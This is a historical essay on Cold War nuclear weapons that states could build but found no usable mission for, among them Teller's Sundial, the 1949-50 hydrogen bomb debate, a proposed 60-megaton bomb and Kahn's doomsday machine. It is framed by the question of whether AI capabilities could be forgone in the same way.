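# Weapons that states could build but had no use for, and whether AI capabilities could be forgone the same way

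## What is a weapon without a usable mission?

In July 1954, the physicist Edward Teller told a committee of scientists advising the US government that his laboratory was working on a 10,000-megaton bomb (Wellerstein 2021, *An unearthly spectacle*). A bomb's yield is its explosive energy, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons. Nobody built Teller's bomb, although the United States was in an arms race with the Soviet Union and had just tested a 15-megaton weapon. What keeps a state from building a weapon it could build?

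This question came up repeatedly during the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union considered bombs of 100 megatons or more. Both countries, along with Britain and Iraq, worked on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States also spent years on nuclear-powered aircraft and a nuclear-powered missile. All of these projects were shelved before regular service, some at the design stage and others after a successful test. Other weapons, including the hydrogen bomb, went into service over the objections of the government's own scientific advisers.

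People who worry about advanced AI have used these cases to ask whether states or companies could similarly choose not to develop a dangerous AI capability. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas lists many technologies that were delayed or dropped, including Teller's giant bomb, and argues that we underestimate how often this happens. But he is cautious about the comparison, because past projects were easier to drop when they were far from completion and offered no profit in the meantime, or when a single institution owned the whole line of work. Both conditions apply much less to AI.

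Teller had taken the opposite view of the hydrogen bomb. "It is out of our powers to prevent it," he wrote to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945, in a letter quoted in Galison and Bernstein's *In any light*. He thought that if the weapon was possible, objectors could only delay it by some years. The hydrogen bomb was built, as he expected, but the 10,000-megaton bomb never was.

### Buildable, and for what?

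A weapon counts as buildable here if responsible experts at the time judged that they could make it with known science and available resources. The definition uses their judgment at the time because experts can get this wrong. Teller's first plan for a hydrogen bomb would never have worked, but physicists had a hard time proving it (Wellerstein 2012, *In Search of a Bigger Boom*), and until they did, the plan remained a serious possibility.

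A weapon has a usable mission if it has an identified target or user, a way to be delivered, and an effect that a decision-maker would want at the price. Wellerstein retells a story from wartime Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, in which Teller kept a blackboard list of imaginary weapons. For the largest of them, the entry under delivery was "Backyard." The bomb would probably have killed everyone on Earth, so there was no point in moving it. It had no particular target, and nobody could want its effect.

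A weapon can also fail for reasons unrelated to its mission. Teller's first hydrogen bomb was in demand but physically unworkable. The nuclear-powered aircraft is closer to a case of excessive cost. The same advisers who heard Teller in July 1954 reaffirmed its importance for national defense (General Advisory Committee, 1954), and Maas attributes its eventual cancellation to risk and cost. States also sometimes give up weapons they could have used. By Maas's count, they undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them, and presumably at least some of those governments could think of a use for an atomic bomb.

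Including "at the price" in the definition lets a historian redescribe any canceled weapon as one that lacked a mission, and the idea then explains nothing. A rough test is to ask whether the armed forces would have had a use for the weapon if it were free. If they would have, the obstacle was cost rather than the lack of a mission.

Even that test is imperfect. In early 1962, a few months after the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb, a scientist at Sandia, the laboratory that did the engineering for US nuclear weapons, reported that the military would like to have a few very large bombs in the stockpile although "no known targets justify such weapons." So a military may accept a free weapon that has no target, because owning it is comforting. Frightening a rival is a similar benefit. I think both can count as missions if someone in authority wants the effect enough to pay for it, but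 a single well-publicized test of the weapon may achieve most of that effect, which leaves little reason to put it into service.

### Where a project stops

A project can stop as an idea, during research, after a test, in production, or at the point of deployment. The US Department of Energy's *U.S. Nuclear Warhead Life Cycle Phases* divides the process more finely into seven phases, starting with a concept study and a feasibility study, followed by full-scale engineering development.

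Projects do not always go through the stages in order. The Mark 41, the most powerful bomb the United States ever fielded, entered service without a test at full strength. Soviet engineers had a bomb of perhaps 20 to 30 megatons ready for testing in 1956, but officials postponed the test, and in 1958 the government decided to dismantle the bomb without testing it.

*Death Dust*, a comparative history of radiological weapons by Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, distinguishes invention, the creation of a new idea, from innovation, the process by which an organization turns the idea into a product and adopts it, and diffusion, the spread of the idea or product to other organizations. The idea of radiological weapons diffused from the United States to the Soviet Union and beyond, and at least three states tested them, but neither superpower's military adopted them, and Potter and colleagues found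 no evidence that any state ever deployed them.

The stage at which a government abandons a weapon affects how strongly the decision shows technological restraint, meaning a choice not to develop or deploy a technology that is within reach. Dropping an idea is weak evidence of restraint because the government gives up almost nothing. Cancelling after a successful test is stronger evidence, because the government has already spent the money and has staff who would like to continue. But that government also keeps the knowledge, so it can restart much faster than one that never began.

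It is also easy to misstate how far a weapon's development went. Maas describes Teller's bomb as left on the drawing board. That is fair for the 10,000-megaton design, but Wellerstein found that Livermore, Teller's laboratory, worked for several more years on a 1,000-megaton companion and planned a prototype test for 1956 that never took place.

### Who decided

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear weapons work under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the President appointed and the Senate confirmed. The Commission could produce bombs only with the President's express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year.

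The Commission worked with two committees. The General Advisory Committee, which heard Teller in 1954, had nine civilian members, met at least four times a year, and gave advice on scientific and technical matters, but it had no power to stop anything. The Military Liaison Committee represented the armed services. If it objected to something the Commission did or failed to do, it could go to the Secretary of War or the Secretary of the Navy, either of whom could take the dispute to the President for a final decision. Congress kept both committees when it passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*. According to The President and the Bomb, in *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the armed services later gained custody of nearly the whole stockpile, though they still needed presidential authority to use it.

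The services influenced weapons development mainly through the military requirement, a formal statement that they needed a weapon of a given kind. The Department of Defense and the Commission agreed on uniform procedures for requesting studies and development work, which formally required someone to write down the weapon's mission. The procedures prescribed a format for a weapon's "Military Characteristics" and for its "Stockpile-to-Target Sequence," the path from storage to use.

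In practice the laboratories often worked ahead of the paperwork. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, complained to the advisers in 1954 that the country did not know what it wanted to do but wanted "to be able to do anything." The minutes of the General Advisory Committee record a similar complaint from its chairman, the physicist I. I. Rabi. He thought Livermore set the objectives of its small-weapons program amateurishly, since nobody there had studied how the war would be fought or what the planes and rockets would carry. The mathematician John von Neumann added that Livermore's objectives came down to doing something riskier than Los Alamos. A laboratory with that aim will produce weapons before anyone has a mission for them, whatever the procedures require.

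The military services could push just as hard. In 1957 the head of Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, made a 60-megaton bomb its top priority. An Atomic Energy commissioner appealed directly to President Eisenhower, who ordered a study. It concluded that the bomb was probably "not appropriate," largely because of the bad publicity it would bring. Strategic Air Command kept asking, but a limit Eisenhower had set on the total yield of the 1958 test series finally blocked a test of the bomb. A weapon could have a formal sponsor, willing designers and a stated use, and still be stopped by a broader presidential decision.

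Soviet practice tended to run in the other direction. Potter and colleagues borrow Matthew Evangelista's comparison of how the two superpowers developed new military technologies. In the American pattern, scientists and officers start the process, build a consensus, promote the weapon and wait for an opening, and high-level officials endorse it at the end. In the Soviet pattern, the system stifles early initiative from below until the leadership responds to some development abroad, then mobilizes for mass production.

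The July 1961 meeting between the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and weapons scientists fits this fairly well. Khrushchev announced that nuclear tests would resume, and when the physicist Andrei Sakharov argued that they were unnecessary, Khrushchev told him to stay out of politics. But accounts of the meeting suggest that one of the scientists proposed the 100-megaton bomb and that Khrushchev seized on it, and Sakharov later wrote that he had thought about such a bomb well before anyone asked for it, so the contrast is one of degree.

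### Cost, usability, doctrine and rivalry

Cost is one of four factors that recur in these decisions. It includes money and the other work the same people could have done. In December 1962 Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned the Secretary of Defense that very large bombs would take much more effort than any weapon the Commission had produced before.

A weapon is usable if it can reach its target and have the wanted effect without intolerable side effects. The Air Staff concluded in the late 1950s that using a 1,000-megaton weapon might be "feasible but not desirable," partly because the lethal radioactivity might not stay inside the enemy's borders. Substitution, where another system does the same job better or more cheaply, usually involves both cost and usability.

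Doctrine is a state's settled view of when and how it would use its forces. Part of the case for the 60-megaton bomb was that it could destroy command posts deep inside mountains, which is a mission only for a state that plans to attack such places. A weapon can therefore gain or lose its mission when doctrine changes, even if its design stays the same.

Arms-race pressure is the push to build something because a rival has it or may get it. Livermore scientists wrote that the Soviet tests of 1961 had "reawakened interest" in high yields, and they proposed another look at weapons of 50 to 1,000 megatons. The Sandia scientist remarked in 1962 that the Soviet explosion had led some Americans to think there must be a good use for such bombs that they had missed. This pressure is hard to classify because it gives people a reason to build a weapon before anyone has a mission for it, and then leads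 them to look for one.

### What the declassified record can show

Most of what historians know about these decisions comes from papers that governments have since released, often with passages removed. In the 1946 Act, Congress created the category of "restricted data," which covers all data on the manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the Commission decides that publication would do no harm. The category protects designs, but the same documents, and sometimes the same sentences, also contain arguments about what the weapons were for. In the released minutes of July 1954, one adviser asks how much of Livermore's effort was going into a project whose name a censor has deleted, and most of Teller's own testimony is still secret.

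The US government also releases records slowly and erratically. The National Security Archive (2023), a research group that requests and publishes government records, described a 12-year backlog of declassification requests, records that officials had pulled from open shelves for two decades, and a CIA report with redactions of details that the agency itself had published in 1992. The group accepts that some refusals are reasonable and does not want officials to release information that would help nuclear proliferation. Released papers can also disappear. An Energy Department database of documents on the Marshall Islands tests vanished, and the group's *Castle BRAVO at 70* draws on a copy that Wellerstein reconstructed.

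Even a complete document may not give the real motive, because officials write with their readers in mind. The General Advisory Committee kept its minutes from the Commission's staff so that members could speak freely, while its chairman's reports went to the Commission, which decided who else saw them. The two accounts of the July 1954 meeting differ accordingly. In the minutes, one member is shocked that a 10,000-megaton bomb "would contaminate the earth," and Rabi dismisses the talk about it as an advertising stunt. The released text of Rabi's report to the Commission's chairman, dated the day after the meeting, does not mention the bomb and expresses only "a certain concern" about Livermore's program as a whole. The passages still deleted could mention it, but the difference in tone is clear.

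Public statements are even less reliable. After the Soviet 50-megaton test in October 1961, the White House announced that the government had considered such weapons years earlier and found that they offered no essential military capability. This fairly described one earlier conclusion, but the White House did not mention that less than two weeks before, the Commission had told President Kennedy how soon the United States could have its own 100-megaton bomb.

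The American files are nevertheless the best available. Potter and colleagues relied heavily on declassified US documents, but for the Soviet program they also needed participants' recollections and investigative reports. Britain closed its files on radiological weapons in 2018 without explanation and reopened them in 2020. Some of the former international inspectors Potter's team interviewed about Iraq did not know the details of its radiological program or remembered them poorly. Explanations of why the Soviet Union or Iraq dropped a weapon therefore deserve less confidence than explanations of why the United States did.

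Some unbuilt projects left no trace, so any list of abandoned technologies is probably too short, as Maas points out. Maas adds that people tend to assume afterward that a dropped weapon could never have worked. I think both points are right, but someone looking for examples of restraint can also make the opposite error and mistake a weapon that nobody wanted for one that a state gave up on principle. Because nobody knows how many projects are missing, we can use the known cases to compare decisions, but not to estimate how often states hold back.

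## Why was the hydrogen bomb built against its advisers' verdict?

In August 1949 hardly anyone in the United States was working on a hydrogen bomb. Physicists had discussed the weapon, which they called the "Super", since 1942 and expected it to release up to a thousand times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. But when Edward Teller, its steadiest advocate, listed topics for a Los Alamos meeting that month, he put it last. Then an American plane picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test. Galison and Bernstein recount that a handful of people began pressing the government to build the Super as fast as it could. Lewis Strauss, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, called on October 5 for a "quantum jump" on the scale of the wartime bomb project. The Berkeley physicists Ernest Lawrence and Luis Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of the congressional committee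 on atomic energy, that the Soviets might already be ahead.

The armed forces had not yet taken a formal position when the Commission asked its General Advisory Committee for advice. Among other things, the Commission asked whether the United States would use a Super if it had one, and whether one Super would be worth two existing bombs, or five, or fifty. The officers who met the committee at the end of October had no agreed answer. Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the bomb's chief value was "psychological." Two weeks later Robert LeBaron, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, admitted that military analysts had not thought deeply about how they might use it. This did not worry him much because, he said, people always had new ideas about what to do with a weapon once it existed.

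### What the committee objected to

Eight members of the General Advisory Committee attended (Glenn Seaborg was in Europe), and none of them would endorse a high-priority program. In the report they finished on October 30 (General Advisory Committee, 1949), they gave "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" a better than even chance of success within five years. Critics later accused the chairman, J. Robert Oppenheimer, of making the prospects look worse than they were. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, rejected the charge in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975). He thought the forecast could hardly have been more positive given what anyone knew in 1949. The members also asked in the report for more bomb material and for atomic weapons suited to the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

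The committee thought the Super would destroy hundreds of square miles. It could not say whether the bomb would do more damage per dollar than ordinary atomic (fission) bombs, given the planes likely to be available in the next few years. Smaller versions might be possible, but the members saw no chance that they would be an economical alternative to fission bombs. They knew of no peaceful use for the Super. It would be too large to hit only military targets, so using it would carry "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had.

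The Super did have a possible target, since a large city was big enough for it. The committee objected that the only thing the bomb did better than existing ones was something no government should want to do, and that existing bombs could already do plenty of damage. Only the second objection can be checked by calculation.

In December, Lee DuBridge, a committee member and the president of Caltech, compared the Super with atomic bombs. The area that a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a thousand times the energy destroys only a hundred times the area. DuBridge thought thirty atomic bombs could probably do the same job against any realistic target. He also estimated that each Super would use up resources that could have made eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he concluded that the Super, which he opposed, was perhaps two or three times cheaper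 for the area destroyed. He added that the bomber carrying a Super would need about as large an escort as the thirty planes it replaced, and that delivery by ship would favor the Soviet Union, which had fewer important ports to lose.

### A refusal and a proposed pledge

The committee split over what kind of commitment the United States should make. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote the majority's statement, and Oppenheimer, DuBridge and three others signed it. They wrote, "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." They thought the danger to mankind wholly outweighed any military advantage and that the bomb might become a weapon of genocide. They argued that if the Soviet Union built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a super bomb. They also hoped that by holding back, the United States could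 set limits on war "by example."

Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi condemned the weapon even more strongly, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light." But they wanted the President to pair an American renunciation with an invitation to other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors. The committee had concluded that the only way to be sure a design worked was to explode it, and Fermi and Rabi thought the United States would very probably detect another country's test. If a country broke the pledge, the United States could still retaliate with its atomic stockpile.

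Galison and Bernstein find a gap in this reasoning. Both groups held that atomic bombs were enough for retaliation. If so, a Soviet breach would give the United States no military reason to build a Super. Yet Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Neither group explained whether the need for a Super after a breach would be strategic, diplomatic or psychological. The members also did not explain why they now opposed the bomb after supporting slow work on it since early 1947.

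The five commissioners were divided too. On November 9 their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent the President a joint memorandum, published as *The Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Lilienthal) to President Truman* (1949). Three commissioners recommended against developing the bomb at that time. All five agreed that, compared with more fission bombs, a Super program might not greatly increase the area the United States could destroy by 1956. Lilienthal thought it would add nothing to the country's strength and would feed a public illusion that such weapons offered cheap security. Gordon Dean disagreed. He thought the bomb might deter a Soviet attack, and he objected to renouncing it before anyone had properly judged its military value. He wanted to approach the Kremlin secretly and go ahead with the bomb if that failed. The physicist Henry Smyth argued that a decision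 against the bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

### The case for the Super

In a November 21 letter to Truman, published as *The Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman* (1949), McMahon attacked the Super's opponents for claiming both that it was uniquely terrible and that its military value was doubtful. If it did no more than existing bombs, he asked, why single it out? His objection is stronger against the claim that atomic bombs could do the same job than against the moral claim, because a weapon can be both terrible and useless if its extra destruction falls on people whom nobody has a reason to kill.

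McMahon replied that he saw no moral line between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did equal damage. He cited the fire raids on Hamburg and Tokyo, and calculated that 143 atomic bombs would destroy the same thousand square miles as one large Super. He answered the charge that the bomb was fit only for killing civilians by saying that the attacker could warn a city's inhabitants to leave first.

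McMahon also tried to supply the mission the Super lacked. He argued that dropping a few on the largest industrial areas would free hundreds of atomic bombs for use against air and naval bases, weakening the enemy's ability to strike back, and that a Super could miss by ten miles and still serve its purpose. He accepted that Moscow and Leningrad covered only about 120 and 110 square miles, and that opponents counted barely two or three Soviet cities large enough to justify the bomb. He expected Soviet industry to add more, and he listed other targets: fleets, troops massing for an invasion, oil fields, strings of airstrips, submarine pens, even guerrilla fighters. Some of these were plausible, but others seem to have been chosen after he had settled on the weapon, since it is hard to imagine a general wanting to clear guerrillas by destroying everything for miles around them.

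The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) gave their formal view two days later. The first item on their list was that sole Soviet possession of the bomb "would be intolerable." They also thought that a number of Supers could replace a larger number of atomic bombs, that the country could afford them, and that the weapon might deter war and would add flexibility to war plans. In January they answered the charge of genocide, writing that they did not intend to destroy large cities for their own sake, only such targets as were necessary to win. They estimated that developing one weapon to establish whether it was feasible would cost $100 million to $200 million.

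Strauss's argument for the bomb depended even less on a specific military use. In his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), he argued that the United States "must be as completely armed as any possible enemy." He thought the bomb could be useful against a mobilized army or an invasion fleet, but left the Department of Defense to judge its value as a weapon. "A government of atheists," he wrote, was unlikely to give up the bomb on moral grounds. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American renunciation, and feared that a later reversal could look like hostile intent.

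Strauss's argument is arms-race pressure in nearly pure form. A person can accept it without knowing what the bomb is for, and doubts about targets do not refute it. The only effective reply was the committee's claim that a country with plenty of atomic bombs would not be at the mercy of a country with Supers. Anyone who rejected that claim had little reason to care whether McMahon's list was any good.

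### Truman's decision

Truman gave the question to Lilienthal, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Secretary of State Dean Acheson. Johnson favored the bomb and Lilienthal opposed it, so Acheson's vote mattered most. Acheson had listened to Oppenheimer but, an associate recalled, could not see how anyone would persuade a paranoid adversary to disarm "by example." Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other, and the three men met as a group only twice. By late January, two commissioners who had opposed the bomb were wavering. Smyth had hinted that he might now support it, and the other said he did not know what his views were. Truman said the Joint Chiefs' January paper "made a lot of sense."

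On January 31, 1950, the three men, Lilienthal reluctantly among them, took a unanimous recommendation to the President in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. In his letter to Lilienthal that day, Truman (1950) directed the Commission to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible, left the scale and pace of the work to the Commission and the Defense Department, and forbade officials to release further information without his approval. He told the public less, announcing in the *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that the Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including this one, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. The advisory committee had asked him to release enough facts for a public statement of policy, and McMahon had also wanted to put the question to the public. A Gallup poll from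 that week found 73 percent in favor of the bomb and 18 percent against, although about half of those polled wanted to try for an agreement with the Soviets first.

Truman had formally approved only an effort to find out whether the bomb would work. Acheson had wanted the recommendation to defer any decision on production, but Johnson objected and Acheson gave way. Their staffs understood that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce and stockpile the weapon. That warning was part of the advice to Truman and is preserved in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the strategic review he ordered the same day. The day after approving the effort, Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, had spied for the Soviet Union. On March 10 he secretly ordered preparations for production, though nobody yet knew whether the bomb could work. In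 July he asked Congress for $260 million for new plants to carry out the January directive, as he explained in his *Statement by the President Regarding a Request for Supplemental Appropriations* (1950).

Galison and Bernstein call the January decision "virtually inevitable," given Truman's own inclinations, his concern about Congress and the public, and his respect for Acheson. They note that another historian, David Rosenberg, treats as central the secret military studies with bleak conclusions about what atomic bombing could achieve against the Soviet Union. On Rosenberg's reading, the armed forces had a real gap that a bigger bomb might fill. But one of the two studies that Galison and Bernstein cite dates from February 10, 1950, so it can help explain only the March order.

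Later events suggest that the bomb's military mission was only a small part of the reason for building it. Through 1950 the design that the committee had considered looked worse and worse. Dean, by then the Commission's chairman, told Congress in November that building one hydrogen bomb might mean giving up a hundred or more ordinary ones. Judged by the damage the same resources could do, the program should have been stopped then, but the government kept it alive. Early in 1951 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach that removed many of the technical obstacles. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had refused on moral grounds to work on the bomb, had already agreed to consult after the Korean War began, and he now joined the effort. Oppenheimer later called the new design "technically sweet" and said that in such cases people go ahead and argue about the use afterward. In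 1952 he sat on a State Department panel that tried to head off the first full test, hoping to agree on a ban with the Soviet Union, but the panel found no support in Washington.

### Could the United States have waited?

York thought so, and he tested the idea by working out two alternative histories. In both, the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs, while the Soviet Union keeps working on the Super anyway. York compared these with what actually happened. The United States exploded a 10-megaton device in November 1952 and a 500-kiloton fission bomb later that month. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb of a few hundred kilotons in August 1953 and its first true Super, of a few megatons, in November 1955.

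In York's "worst plausible" scenario, the Soviets test their Super in November 1955. The United States learns at once that the Soviet test of 1953 was partly thermonuclear, starts a crash program with better computers than it had in 1950, and tests its own Super between September 1955 and April 1956. York concluded that a gap of a few months would not have upset the balance, because it takes years to go from a first test to a large number of deployed weapons and the United States had the greater production capacity. In the scenario he considered most probable, the United States tests first, because the Soviets have no American test in 1952 to show them that a much better design exists and need until 1957 or 1958.

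York also thought a delay might have pushed the question into the years of Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in arms control than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the odds of a better outcome well below even but thought it worth the risk.

The weakest step in York's argument is the assumption that the United States would have caught up quickly. Teller and Ulam found their idea while working on calculations for a 1951 test that the government had added in response to the first Soviet bomb. Without the Super program that test might never have happened, and nobody can say how soon someone would otherwise have had the idea. York's argument also relies on knowing when the Soviets succeeded, which Truman could not know. As McMahon reminded him, American and British intelligence had just misjudged the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb by three years. York makes a good case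 that waiting would have been safe, but it is harder to show that Truman should have been confident of it in January 1950.

Sakharov, who worked on the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would not have believed in American restraint. Strauss had predicted as much. This was a scientist's judgment about politicians, written decades afterward, but it fits York's observation that both countries began high-priority programs at about the same time, in late 1949 and early 1950. Sakharov's judgment counts against the majority's hope of leading by example, and against Oppenheimer's remark to Alvarez that the Soviets would not build the bomb if the Americans did not. It only slightly weakens York's argument that waiting was safe, because York had assumed from the start that the Soviets would carry on.

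Fermi and Rabi proposed a mutual pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They relied on detection more than on trust, and they were right that a Soviet test would be noticed. But a government that took the offer for a trick could have signed the pledge and kept working until it was ready to test. McMahon asked what good it would do to learn of a Soviet bomb at that point if the United States was far behind. York would answer that the United States would not have been far enough behind for it to matter. Truman's announcement did not offer such a pledge, so nobody found out how Stalin would have responded.

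### How the verdict aged

Several of the committee's judgments held up well. It forecast success within five years, and the first large test came after three. A bomb that a plane could carry came in March 1954. The committee also warned that owning the bomb would damage America's reputation, and the 1954 test did. The explosion was nearly twice as powerful as predicted, and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of them. After the protests that followed, Eisenhower told his advisers that the world might go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers." He and his Secretary of State seriously considered halting tests, until the Joint Chiefs, the Secretary of Defense and Strauss talked him out of it.

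The committee was wrong to conclude that smaller hydrogen bombs had no chance of being economical. It had said that it was judging a vague design and the planes of "the years immediately ahead," and a better design in 1951 made the weapon comparatively cheap. Thermonuclear warheads later became standard on long-range missiles. A missile could carry much less than a bomber, and early missiles often missed by miles, so they needed a light warhead with a high yield. Fission bombs were poorly suited to this use, and McMahon's long list of uses for the hydrogen bomb did not include it.

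LeBaron was therefore right that people would find uses for the weapon once it existed. But his remark is almost no help in deciding whether to build a weapon, because an official can say the same about any weapon, including those for which no one ever found a use.

The change also weakened the committee's moral case against the bomb, which rested on the bomb's size. Fermi and Rabi wrote that the Super was an advantage only if it was 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as ordinary atomic bombs, and they argued that no one could confine a weapon of that size to a military target. Many of the thermonuclear warheads that later went onto missiles were less powerful than the 500-kiloton fission bomb of 1952. They could still kill enormous numbers of people, but the 1949 argument had been about a much larger weapon.

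## Why did bombs of 100 megatons and more never enter service?

Hydrogen bombs found their lasting use on missiles, which needed light warheads. Edward Teller thought much larger bombs could be useful too. In July 1954 he described a 10,000-megaton bomb to the General Advisory Committee. It was called Sundial, and its 1,000-megaton companion was called Gnomon. Wellerstein cites a 1963 study which estimated that a 10,000-megaton explosion high above the Earth could set fires across a circle 500 miles wide, roughly the area of France.

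### Gnomon and Sundial

Rabi dismissed the idea as an advertising stunt, and Livermore had reason to seek publicity. It was a new laboratory, the only hydrogen bomb it had tested that spring had failed, and the Atomic Energy Commission had canceled another of Teller's designs because it relied on the same principle. Wellerstein suspects that Teller, stung by this, responded with a more ambitious proposal. A scientist who had worked with Teller gave Wellerstein a kinder account, saying Teller was perfectly serious about the bomb "until the next enthusiasm took over."

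If Rabi meant that nothing would come of it, he was wrong, because Livermore had produced at least 40 reports on Gnomon by March 1955. It is not publicly known why the prototype test planned for 1956 never took place. In 2015 Wellerstein obtained a few of the reports through a freedom of information request, but officials had blacked out nearly every word except the dates and report numbers. The names Gnomon and Sundial are legible on only one known copy of the 1954 minutes.

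Several explanations fit the surviving records. A December 1955 memo titled "Tsunami Problem" mentions a projected 60-megaton test, so worry about the side effects of testing may have weakened support for the project. Teller may have turned to other work, since he later championed warheads small enough for submarine missiles. Or perhaps nobody in the armed forces wanted such a large bomb. Norris Bradbury, who ran the rival laboratory at Los Alamos, told the same meeting that the high end of the scale was nearly finished. He asked what else the country needed if it could routinely make 3-megaton warheads that were easy to deliver. Bradbury had his own laboratory's interests to protect, but the released papers contain no answer to his question.

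They also contain no decision to renounce the weapon. The advisers' shock is documented, but work on Sundial continued afterward, so it is poor evidence that moral revulsion stops weapons.

### Sixty megatons for Strategic Air Command

Three years later, General Thomas Power of Strategic Air Command wanted a 60-megaton bomb for use against cities and command posts inside mountains. The United States was then building a command post of this kind at Raven Rock, so it was reasonable to expect Soviet ones.

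Thomas Murray, an atomic energy commissioner, had been arguing against large bombs for some time. In March 1955, his *Letter From the Commissioner of the Atomic Energy Commission* proposed a moratorium on testing large thermonuclear weapons and argued that it would preserve the American lead. Anderson's *Letter From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs* replied that the agencies concerned did not think such an offer was in the country's interest. In a later letter, Murray asked the President to stop multi-megaton tests anyway and to speed up tests of very small weapons.

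In his 1957 appeal to Eisenhower against the 60-megaton bomb, he asked whether it was consistent with "moral law," which in his view required moderate and discriminate force. The officials who then studied the question sided with him because of the bad publicity, but they rejected his moral argument, holding that large weapons raised the same moral issues as other weapons of mass destruction. The advisers of 1949 had based their moral case against the hydrogen bomb on its size, but by 1957 the government had decided that size made no moral difference. That left publicity as the main objection, and it could weaken after a rival's test, when the public might start asking why its own side has no such bomb.

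Eisenhower also seems to have had doubts. On August 9, according to *Memorandum for Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (Strauss, 1957), he would not decide on the 1958 test series, the disarmament negotiations or a letter about a "Class A" weapon, possibly this one, until he had heard Strauss's view. Strauss, by then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, defended high yields as a way to make up for aiming errors. In reply, Eisenhower played down what a 40-megaton weapon would do, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*. He approved only the tests that Strauss could certify as absolutely necessary, as Strauss reminded him in September. According to Wellerstein, Eisenhower capped the total yield of the series at 15 megatons, a quarter of what Power wanted from one bomb.

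The cap stopped the test, but Livermore assured Strategic Air Command that it could supply a 60-megaton or a 45-megaton version without one. Nobody took up the offer. The Air Force instead got the Mark 41, which had a yield of about 25 megatons, and a B-52 could carry two. Together, the two bombs had most of the yield Power had asked for, and they could hit two separate places.

Early in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the US Air Force Chief of Staff asked whether bombs of 100 to 1,000 megatons were feasible. The Air Staff thought a 1,000-megaton bomb would be unwise to use because of its radioactivity and might be impractical even to test. But in April 1959 the Air Force Council postponed taking a position on the weapon.

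### Kahn's doomsday machine

The Air Staff worried that the user could not confine the effect. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, which did much of its research for the Air Force, considered the extreme case in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He imagined a device that could do nothing but destroy all human life. In the passage reprinted as *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014), he supposed that it would cost $10 billion, that its owner would bury it thousands of feet underground, and that a computer would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States.

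*Herman Kahn* (Wohlstetter, 2010) lists six qualities Kahn wanted in a deterrent: frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. His Doomsday Machine does very well on the first four. Nothing could be more frightening. It is inexorable because a computer decides, so an enemy cannot hope that the President will lose his nerve. It is persuasive because an attacker needs no subtle reasoning to see what will happen. Its price of ten billion dollars was a fraction of a year's defense budget. Kahn even allowed that, coding errors aside, the machine seemed the "ideal" way to deter a direct attack.

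Kahn's Doomsday Machine cannot be adequately controlled. Kahn thought planners had to consider what happens if deterrence breaks down, and with this machine everyone dies before anyone has a chance to intervene. Putting a human in charge of the trigger does not help much, because a handful of people would then have the power to kill everyone in the world. Kahn doubted that the United States, NATO or perhaps even the Soviet Union would spend billions to give anyone that power. He thought most leaders would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or make concessions to the point of surrender.

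Kahn described a more ambitious version of the machine, whose owner publishes a list of forbidden acts and threatens to blow up the world over any violation. The Soviets would rush to build their own and publish their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side's machine. A state can respond to most weapons by matching them, but if both sides had this machine, neither could obey the other's list.

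Kahn said he had once avoided talking about the doomsday machine in case "some colonel" wrote a formal requirement for it. To his surprise, everyone found it unacceptable. Moral and political objections aside, he thought the main reason was that both superpowers had too much to lose. On that reasoning, the machine's usefulness depends on who owns it, and a government that expects to lose everything might find a use for it. Kahn worried elsewhere about a future state "desperate or ambitious enough to gamble all."

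The fear about the colonel was reasonable, since the Air Force had asked about 1,000-megaton bombs two years earlier. A bomb of that size is far less destructive than a doomsday machine, but it has the same defect, because its owner has little control over who suffers if it is used. A country can threaten as much destruction with an arsenal of smaller weapons and avoid that defect, because a commander can choose how many to fire, if any. Around 1960 the American stockpile had a total yield of more than 20,000 megatons, twice that of Sundial, spread over thousands of weapons.

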